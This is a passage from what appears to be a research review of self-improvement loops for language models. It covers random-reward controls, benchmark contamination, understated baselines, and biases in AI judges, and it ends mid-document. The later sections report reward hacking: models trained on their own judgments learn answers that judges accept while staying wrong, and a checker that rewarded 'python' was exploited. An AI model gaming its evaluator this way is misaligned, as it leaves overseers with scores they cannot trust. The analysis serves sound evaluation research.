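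Agent0 also gives less weight to questions on which the solver's answers disagree, since their labels are more likely to be wrong. It allows larger updates on these questions so that rarer lines of reasoning can emerge. Replacing both changes with standard GRPO lowered scores by 2.0 points. Scores rose in each of the three rounds that Xia and colleagues ran, but three rounds are too few to show whether these changes delay a collapse.

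Two further methods bring in material from outside the model. R-Few, whose authors include several of R-Zero's, shows the questioner a small pool of human-labelled examples. SPICE has the model write questions about documents that it retrieves. Mishra lists their published scores on Qwen3-4B-Base beside those of R-Zero:

| Method | Outside material | Average over seven maths tests |
|---|---|---|
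| R-Zero | None | 49.9 |
| R-Few, 1% setting | Human-labelled examples | 48.6 |
| R-Few, 5% setting | Human-labelled examples | 49.1 |
| SPICE | Retrieved documents | 50.6 |

On these figures, human examples did not raise the score. SPICE's small lead depends on AIME 2025, a 30-problem test on which it scored 19.1 and R-Zero 9.6. Without that test, R-Zero's average is slightly higher. The scores come from different papers, and differences in evaluation alone could produce gaps of this size. According to Mishra, the human examples delay the point at which R-Few stops improving, a benefit that would not show up in peak scores. It is therefore unknown how much of R-Zero's long-run loss either method would recover.

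A more drastic remedy is to stop training the questioner. *A-RSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a vision-language model write a library of programs once, before training. Each program draws an image such as a chart, generates a question about it and computes the answer from the data used to draw it. The solver trains on a pool of these tasks. The system monitors the training logs and replaces the pool when too few tasks still produce the mix of right and wrong answers that GRPO needs.

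The average score over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.77 after an initial stage of training to 61.05 after eight more stages. At the sixth stage, the model with refreshed tasks scored 60.40, while one that kept training on the old pool scored 58.35. Replacing the pool at every stage used four times as many new tasks but ended at 60.64, so the extra tasks did not help. Liu and colleagues also found that choosing replacement tasks by difficulty did no better than choosing them at random.

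A-RSI kept improving without the vote or the trained questioner, the two parts that deteriorated in R-Zero. Its model and benchmarks differ from R-Zero's, so the comparison can't show whether dropping the vote or dropping the trained questioner mattered more. The method is also much narrower than R-Zero was meant to be, because the solver can only practise the kinds of task that the fixed programs produce.

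## Random rewards, contaminated tests and understated baselines

R-Zero was still improving Qwen3-4B-Base in its third round, when more than a third of the pseudo-labels were wrong. One way to test how much the labels contributed is to repeat the training with a random reward, such as a coin flip for each answer. Any gain that remains can't have come from the labels. A self-improvement loop for maths should beat this control before anyone credits its gain to the model's own votes or judgments.

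### A coin flip as the reward

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran the control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics version of Qwen. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers per problem, and varied only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4 on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | It matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
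| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most frequent answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | It matches a wrong answer that won the untrained model's vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains a box for the final answer, whatever is inside | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random, with a probability of 50%, produced almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards. Probabilities of 70%, 30% and even 0.1% eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. A probability of zero left the score unchanged, because every advantage was then zero.

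Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, proposes splitting such a gain into three parts:

$$a_{\text{true}}-a_{\text{start}}=(a_{\text{random}}-a_{\text{start}})+(a_{\text{vote}}-a_{\text{random}})+(a_{\text{true}}-a_{\text{vote}})$$

Each $a$ is the accuracy after training with that reward, and $a_{\text{start}}$ is the accuracy before training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the three parts are 21.4, 5.7 and 2.0 points. The second matters most for self-improvement, because a loop can reward answers by vote but has no answer key. Of the headline gain of 27.1 points, voting added 5.7 to what random rewards achieved. On 500 problems, 5.7 points is barely more than sampling error, and 2.0 points is well within it. Gao expected the first part to be close to zero, as it was in the simulation that most of that paper relies on, so the simulation must lack whatever made Qwen improve with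 random rewards.

The effect did not extend to most other models. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model and eight models not specialised for mathematics. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. On Llama 3 and on OLMo 2, whose developer also publishes its training data, rewards unrelated to correctness nearly always left scores flat or lowered them. The OLMo models improved substantially only with true rewards.

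The same team re-ran TTRL, which trains on majority votes, on all ten models, using its released code and original settings. TTRL produced strong gains on the Qwen models but often none on the others. Poor tuning may explain some of these failures, because the team did not search for settings that suited the new models. When the team also re-ran a method that trains on a single example, its Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8 on MATH-500, while the original team's checkpoint scored 71.2.

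### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a tendency the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and instead predicted its output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of the answers contained code.

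After 150 steps with random rewards, the model's score had risen from 49.4 to 65.0. About four fifths of that gain came from the 142 problems on which it had switched from plain language to code, where its accuracy rose from 24% to 69%. On problems where it had used code all along, accuracy fell slightly, from 61% to 58%. So the model was choosing a better approach more often, without getting better at using code.

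Changing the prompt had a similar effect. When the researchers made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model scored 64.4, a gain of 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4. Llama normally wrote no code, and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with code than without it.

Discouraging a bad habit helped, as expected if the habit matters. A fine-tuned OLMo 2 model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Rewarding this model for format or for incorrect answers made it worse. When the researchers also withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the same two rewards produced gains of 8.9 and 5.5 points.

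Writing code can't be the only habit behind these gains. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B received no reward for answers containing code, the format reward no longer produced a gain, but incorrect rewards still improved its MATH-500 score. Shao and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining gain came from less repetitive answers.

Random rewards give some answers a positive advantage and others a negative one, so over many answers their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance and strengthens habits the model already has. With their settings, clipping in GRPO blocks further increases once a token's probability has grown by more than 20% since the model sampled the answer, and further decreases once it has shrunk by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02. Clipping can therefore block only its decreases,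 and the token tends to become more likely. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, so clipping often blocks its increases.

Random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain when clipping was disabled, which was done in three ways. This evidence is somewhat weak because two of the ways also cut the number of training updates to an eighth. In the third, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs reached high scores by chance.

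Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a related bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions with the same average payoff. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree that clipping supplies the learning signal. They derive bounds on the size of its effect and conclude that it is too weak to improve performance directly. In their account, clipping makes the model's output more predictable, but this alone doesn't guarantee better answers, since a model can also grow more confident in its mistakes. Both groups agree that clipping concentrates a model on what it already tends to do, and whether that raises a score depends on what those tendencies are.

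### Problems the model had seen before

Qwen may also have memorized the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue the text. The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing part exactly.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
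| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after both models, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%. Copies of MATH-500 were almost certainly in Qwen's training data. A model can sometimes guess how a short question ends, but guessing can't give Qwen a lead this large on one test and almost none on the other.

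The gains from random rewards partly follow the same pattern. Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, all rewards except the true ones changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

To make a test that could not have leaked, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions with different rewards. Correct rewards steadily improved the model past its original ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly reduced the model's accuracy. They concluded that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in maths, explains the success of random rewards on the usual benchmarks.

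The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the clean test changed the task as well as removing the leak. Evaluating a long expression to many decimal places requires a different approach from solving a competition problem, and Qwen may have had no better method to switch to. New competition problems about as hard as those in MATH-500 would be a fairer comparison.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the trained model for signs of memorization. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full texts. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers to a few middle layers of Qwen. By scaling the activity of particular neurons there, they could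 raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated problems.

These results make it hard to deny that memorization plays a part, but they do not measure how large a part. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes that leakage explains the improvement they were trying to explain. Contamination alone also does not easily explain the results on Minerva, which showed one of the largest shifts in their experiments even though Qwen could complete almost none of its truncated problems. Scores on LiveMathBench improved slightly too, and the same questions improved whichever reward the model had trained on. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to ability the model already had.

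In a repeat of the truncated-problem test, Qwen3-8B showed the same contamination pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama and OLMo showed none. Most of the evidence for R-Zero comes from Qwen3 models, and its seven maths tests include MATH-500 and AMC. The contamination alone doesn't show that R-Zero's gains came from memory. Running R-Zero with random rewards on the same models would show how much of the gains depended on its votes.

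### Gains from noise outside the Qwen family

Contamination can't be the whole explanation if random rewards also help models that have not memorised the tests. Chen, Li and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models of up to 32 billion parameters. QwQ comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, so only the Llama result is independent of Qwen. The researchers mostly measured gains on MATH-500, where Llama-3.1-8B shows little sign of contamination. Some of their models were distilled (trained on another model's output), which may explain why the researchers found gains in Llama when Shao and colleagues mostly did not.

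Their explanation is that stronger models suffer less from random rewards. If 14 of a model's 16 answers to a problem are right, rewarding answers by coin flip rewards one wrong answer on average, compared with six if only four are right. But Shao and colleagues point out that random rewards also penalise right answers as often as they reward them. A high share of right answers therefore better explains why random rewards do little harm to a strong model than why they help it.

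*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this account on two checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of pre-training, which uses mostly web text. The later one had trained on five billion more tokens from mid-training, a stage with more carefully selected and task-focused data. The researchers collected each checkpoint's answers to synthetic arithmetic problems and assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, so that both received identical answers with identical rewards. They ran each combination of checkpoint and answer set 16 times.

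| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so that number can't explain the difference. Something the model had learned in mid-training let it gain more from the same noisy rewards.

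However, the best runs overstate how much random rewards usually helped in this setting. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, but the average gain over all 16 runs was 4.5, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The later checkpoint's gains from its own answers depended less on a single run.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of every training question with random tokens. A mid-training checkpoint's accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training contained no valid questions or informative rewards, so it could not have taught the model any arithmetic facts. It probably made the model more likely to use a method it had already learned.

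Because the problems were synthetic, the model could not have memorised them. But mid-training may well have included many problems of the same kind, and practice on those would not count as contamination. The results therefore fit Shao and colleagues' explanation better than one based only on leaked answers. They are in some tension with the flat scores Shao and colleagues obtained on OLMo 2, though those test problems were harder, and a handful of runs could easily miss an improvement that appears only occasionally.

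### Starting scores that were too low

Part of the measured gain may exist only because the starting model scored lower than it should have, a possibility that all of these explanations leave out. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow a chat format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that wrapping each question in the official chat template substantially lowered its accuracy. Training with the template then taught the model to handle the format, so much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy it already had without the template. Alibaba's chat-trained version of the same model gained very little.

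Answer checkers can cause similar errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring, reports that the method of extracting the final answer can shift MATH benchmark scores by up to 10 points. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Part of a model's gain can therefore come from learning the answer format the checker expects, as may have happened with R-Zero.

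In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in seven papers with those in official releases and in the standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's standardised score on MATH-500 was 64.3, about 15 points above the figure in *Spurious Rewards*. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team reports that the untrained model scored about 68.8 with meaningless Latin-style placeholder text as the prompt around each question, 19.4 points higher than with Qwen's default prompt.

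The choice of starting score changes the gains a great deal:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 | Gain over 68.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Incorrect | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 |

With the placeholder prompt as the starting point, random rewards added only two points. The difference between true and random rewards is 7.7 points in every column because it doesn't depend on where the model started. This is another reason to compare a loop with a noise control as well as with its starting model.

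The last two columns mix prompts, and a commenter on the audit objected to this. A better evaluation might add 15 points to every score, before and after training, and leave the gain unchanged. The commenter said the key check was to evaluate a model the same way before and after training. The auditors agreed that this would be ideal, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers had not released their trained models. They defended the corrected baseline, noting that the papers on Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo reported scores of 64.8 and 63.6 for the same model. Their main point was narrower, that if different test settings can raise accuracy as much as training does, the training has not clearly improved reasoning.

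Shao and colleagues replied that the Spurious Rewards results held across several prompts, even though the untrained model's score varied. If so, better prompts reduce the gain but do not remove it. By February 2026, they had also revised their abstract to warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen may not reflect real improvements in capability. Yan and colleagues used a trained checkpoint, so one did become available. Testing it and the untrained model with the same set of prompts could settle much of the dispute.

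### The audit of label-free methods

Four of the other papers in the audit train a model without correct answers, so they are close relatives of the self-improvement loops that use majority votes. One is Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, who introduced RENT. It rewards a model for being certain of its own output. Intuitor uses a different measure of certainty, and a third method minimises the entropy of the output directly. The fourth, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewards agreement among the model's own answers. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* summarises the auditors' objections to each:

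| Method | Objection to the starting score | What happens to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| RENT | The starting model could not follow the answer format for GSM8K | With the usual boxed format, the starting model beats the trained one |
| Intuitor | The test used no worked examples and a poor answer format | The official score with worked examples matches or exceeds the trained model's |
| Entropy minimisation | The sampling temperature was too low | Probably smaller, by an unknown amount |
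| Self-training on agreement | The score was far below those in other evaluations | Probably smaller, by an unknown amount |

The objections to RENT and Intuitor are more serious, because fixing the prompt or format alone matched the trained model. The comparison is still not fully fair, since Intuitor's model answered without worked examples and the official score allowed them. Chandak and colleagues argue that a method which improves reasoning should at least beat a fix that requires no training. For the last two methods, the audit gives a reason to distrust the size of the gain but does not estimate how much would remain.

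A random-reward control would be especially useful for methods that reward certainty. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, random rewards also make a model more certain, through clipping, so the two kinds of training could produce similar gains for the same reason. The control would show whether the model's certainty contains any information about which answers are right.

### Luck between runs

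A comparison with random rewards also needs enough runs to separate a real difference from luck. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between seeds. Shao and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each AIME problem, which should cut that to between 2 and 5 points, but the difference between two such averages would still have a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 15 points either way. The small gains on AIME 2025 are within that range, and even the 10.2-point gains on AIME 2024, equal to about three problems, might be. Several rewards gave gains of about that size, which makes luck less likely, but all of these gains were measured from the same starting score, so an error in that score would affect them all.

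Averaging more answers from one trained model doesn't remove the effect of chance in training. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the same data and procedure gave almost nothing in most runs and 66.5 points in one. A researcher who ran that experiment once would probably have concluded that random rewards don't work, but with luck might have concluded that they work very well. The effect was steadier on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where Shao and colleagues saw consistent gains from random rewards across several seeds with clipping on.

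Measured gains also depend on when training stops. An early account by co-author Nathan Lambert, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (Interconnects), gave gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for true ones, compared with 21.4 and 29.1 in the paper. In the paper's data, the run with random rewards had gained 15.6 points after 150 steps and was still improving. The run with format rewards had gained 22.0 points by then but lost more than eight of them by step 300. Either reward could therefore have looked better, depending on when training stopped. A control should get as many steps and seeds as the method it tests.

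### What correct rewards add

True rewards still mattered. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B its largest gain on MATH-500 and a clear lead on AIME 2025, where memorization could not help. With true rewards, the model's use of code rose at first, as it did with the other rewards, but then fell as its accuracy when reasoning in plain language improved. Only true rewards gave the OLMo models substantial gains, and only they reliably helped Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic.

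Experiments that corrupt the reward by degrees fit this picture. Suppose a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones. If the errors are otherwise random, Gupta and Joshi's survey gives the strength of the remaining signal as

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1 and a coin flip has a $J$ of 0. In one of the surveyed studies, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 on MATH-500, close to the 75.9 it reached with clean rewards. When they reversed half the rewards, which leaves a $J$ of 0, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

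This may help explain why a self-improvement loop can work even when many of its pseudo-labels are wrong. However, majority-vote errors are not random, and training can reinforce them. Errors that a model can learn to exploit are worse. In another study in the survey, a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, although encouraging Python had helped Qwen2.5-Math on competition problems.

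The random-reward results are strongest for one mathematical model on tests it had partly memorised. Outside that setting, the quality of a loop's signal does seem to matter, so the evidence does not show that every self-improvement loop is an artefact. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained on AIME from true rewards and majority votes, but not from random, format or incorrect rewards. Absolute Zero, which gets its labels by running code, also improved a Llama model. Self-rewarding raised win rates on open-ended requests, which leaked maths answers can't explain. Even on Qwen3-4B-Base, practice on R-Zero's questions brought a clear gain only after a stronger model had repaired the invalid ones, which would be surprising if any reward were enough.

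## How the measured gain changes with the evaluator

A self-improvement experiment can use a judge both to select the answers that the model learns from and to measure how much the model improved. A flaw in the judge changes the model itself if it affects training, but only the reported gain if it affects evaluation. These effects are hard to separate when the training and evaluation judges reward the same qualities, because the model then improves at exactly what the evaluation rewards.

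### One model, two win rates

Even with the same judge, the measured gain depends on how researchers count the judge's choices. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports several runs of the fourth round of its self-rewarding baseline, all starting from the same checkpoint and differing only in $\rho$, which controls how strongly the selection of training pairs favours short answers.

| | Average answer length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
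|---|---|---|---|
| After round 3 | 1,967 | 34.59% | 34.87% |
| After round 4, $\rho=0$ | 2,063 | 36.11% | 34.68% |
| After round 4, $\rho=0.1$ | 2,005 | 35.37% | 35.49% |
| After round 4, $\rho=0.3$ | 1,806 | 31.95% | 35.83% |

With $\rho$ at 0, which turns off length control in training, the model gained 1.5 points on raw win rate and lost 0.2 on length-controlled win rate. With $\rho$ at 0.3, it lost 2.6 points on raw win rate and gained 1.0 on length-controlled win rate. On 805 prompts, sampling error could produce any one of these changes. But the two metrics rank the three versions in opposite orders, so which training recipe looks best also depends on the metric.

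The length-controlled rate comes from a logistic regression on the judge's choices. In simplified form, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* models the chance that the judge prefers the model's answer to the reference answer as

$$\sigma\big(q + a\tanh(\Delta/s) + d_x\big)$$

Here $q$ is the model's overall advantage over the reference, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The fitted number $a$ measures how much length affects the judge's preference, and $d_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. To get the corrected win rate, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions. If $q$ and $d_x$ are zero and the length term is 0.4, the raw win rate is about 60% and the corrected rate is 50%.

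The length correction removes the part of the measured gain that the regression attributes to length. If a model's longer answers are also more thorough, this may remove some real improvement in quality. The correction does not account for a judge's preference for headings or a confident tone, except where these correlate with length.

### What judges reward besides length

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges on Arena-Hard for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Most of the models were differently fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Across a panel of four judges, ranking the models by style gave the same order as ranking them by overall score. The rank correlation with the overall score was 0.91 for correctness and 0.10 for conciseness.

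A judge that favors an answer may give it high marks for everything, so these correlations don't prove that the judges ignored facts. In a second, more direct test, the researchers altered all of the best-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
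| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because sarcasm changes the whole answer, while one wrong fact changes only a sentence. GPT-4o-mini is also a cheap judge and may miss errors that a stronger one would catch. Still, an evaluation that penalises brevity about five times as heavily as a serious factual error is a poor test of whether a loop has made a model more accurate.

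Feuer and colleagues also compared how four benchmarks ranked eight leading models. Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known answers. These figures are rough, since with eight models a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.9. Chatbot Arena also correlated only moderately with the two collections, at 0.65 and 0.68. Some of the mismatch therefore reflects human preferences, which Arena-Hard's judge was supposed to imitate.

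### Judges and their relatives

A judge may also favour a model that was trained on the judge's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the fine-tuned models against each other.

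The measure takes the win rate a student model gets when its own teacher is the judge and compares it with the student's average win rate across both teachers. Suppose each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other teacher's student 40%. Each student then averages 50%, and its own teacher's rating is 20% above that average, so the score is 20%. In this case, changing the judge changes which student wins.

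The score measures how much judges favour students trained on their own text. Averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 24% on one student model and 28% on the other, and the pair of Llama and Gemini scored 16% and 22%. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. Both large effects involve Gemini, so the experiment doesn't show that every judge favours its students. The bias grew with the share of the judge's text in the training data. It was also greatest for the smallest students, which is a concern because most tests of self-improvement loops use small models.

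A loop's gain is the difference between the scores of two versions of one model, so a judge's constant bias towards that model partly cancels out. The bias doesn't cancel if training makes the model's answers more like the judge's own. This may have happened in the five-model re-run of self-rewarding, where GPT-4o was used in both training and evaluation.

### Rubrics against length, formatting and tone

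Judges may make fewer of these mistakes if they have explicit criteria. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples from RubricBench. An answer's length could mislead the judge in 50 of them, its formatting in another 50, and its tone in the rest. The table gives the share of correct preferences without and with a rubric.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
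| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 to 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.74 | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.50 to 0.78 | 0.48 to 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.38 to 0.80 | 0.54 to 0.80 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.51 to 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 to 0.68 | 0.28 to 0.74 | 0.50 to 0.82 | 0.36 to 0.75 |
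| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.82 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.84 |
| RM-R1 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.66 | 0.47 to 0.65 |
| Nemotron-BRRM | 0.42 to 0.68 | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.65 |

Without a rubric, no judge averaged much better than guessing, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini did clearly worse. The examples were chosen to cover these three biases, so judges should do better on ordinary answers. With 50 examples per category, each figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points. But the rubric helped in all 27 comparisons, so chance can't explain the improvement.

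Even with a rubric, the best judge was wrong on 16% of the examples, and the two specialised reward models at the bottom of the table were wrong on 35%. In a self-improvement loop, these errors may matter more than their frequency suggests, because training makes the model produce more of whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Self-rewarding has always used a general five-point rubric, but the answers in the original experiment still more than doubled in length.

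### Answers that pass without being right

It is easier to tell how badly a training judge misleads a model when the correct answers are known, so *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had models judge their own answers to GSM8K word problems. For each training question, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers and judged whether each was correct. DPO then trained the model to prefer an answer it had accepted to one it had rejected. Zhou used the answer key only to check the final answers.

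On the full test of 1,319 problems, the share of answers that the 4-billion-parameter model accepted rose from 72% to 94%. Its true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge's score therefore ended 74 points above the truth, and the result was similar in all three training runs. Other sizes behaved in the same way on a subset of 128 problems:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers accepted after | Gap after |
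|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 |
| 4B | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 |
| 8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 |
| 14B | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 |

The training changed the answers themselves, since an untrained copy of the judge also accepted more of the wrong ones. For the 8B model, it accepted 44% of the wrong answers from before training and 93% of those from after it. The newly accepted wrong answers were cleanly laid out and shorter on average, and their mistakes were in the arithmetic. In a control run that rewarded answers for matching the answer key, the judge's score stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by three points. This suggests that the problem came from using the judge to assign rewards, rather than from DPO.

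About 51 points of the 74-point gap existed before any training, because the untrained judge accepted 72% of answers when only 21% were right, and self-play added the other 23 points.

Zhou also kept accuracy low on purpose, by turning off the model's reasoning and requiring a short structured reply. This matters because of how the gap is made up. If $e$ is the share of right answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then

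$$\text{gap} = (1-e)f - em \le 1-e$$

A judge that accepts 90% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones overstates a model's accuracy by 71 points if the true accuracy is 20%, but by only 12 points if it is 84%. When Zhou let the 4B model reason normally on a related test, its accuracy before training was 84%, and the gap between its judged and true accuracy after training was 9 points. The judge was still unreliable, accepting 54% of wrong answers, but the model gave fewer of them.

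Large gaps are therefore most likely on problems that the model usually gets wrong, which are also the problems where a self-improvement loop could help the model most. On TruthfulQA, where the model started at 89%, there was no inflation.

### Judges from other families, and several at once

If a model learned to exploit quirks of its own judgment, an unrelated judge should catch the errors. Zhou had other models judge the 4B model's answers:

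| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all agreeing | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including the judges that were not used in it. Requiring judges from three model families to agree gave little protection (bottom row). These figures come from the mildest of the three runs. Across all three, the three-judge panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

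Much of the panel's failure arose because two of the three judges accepted more than 90% of wrong answers, so the panel mostly repeated the third judge's verdict. This is a simpler explanation than Zhou's, which is that the judges share a blind spot. Their errors did overlap, since all three accepted 581 of the same wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected from independent judges with the same acceptance rates.

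When the panel was used as the training judge, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in this training, rose from 56% to 85%. This is stronger evidence that the judges share weaknesses, because training a model to satisfy three of them also led a fourth to accept more of its wrong answers.

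The effect was less consistent in other models. When Gemma-3-12B judged its own answers, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, while accuracy did not change. The other two runs showed no effect. Llama-3.1-8B, which was a much stricter judge of its own answers at the start, showed a weaker effect.

A test on programming problems avoids the objection that Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning. With reasoning left on and no further training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems and selected the one it judged best. The judge's score exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points when it had one program to choose from and by 59 points when it had 16. The true pass rate of the selected programs rose only from 27% to 29%. The wording of the judging prompt had an even larger effect on some other judges. Llama-3.1-8B understated the quality of the programs it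 selected by 11 points with a strict prompt and overstated it by 72 points with a lenient one.

### Solving the problem before judging it

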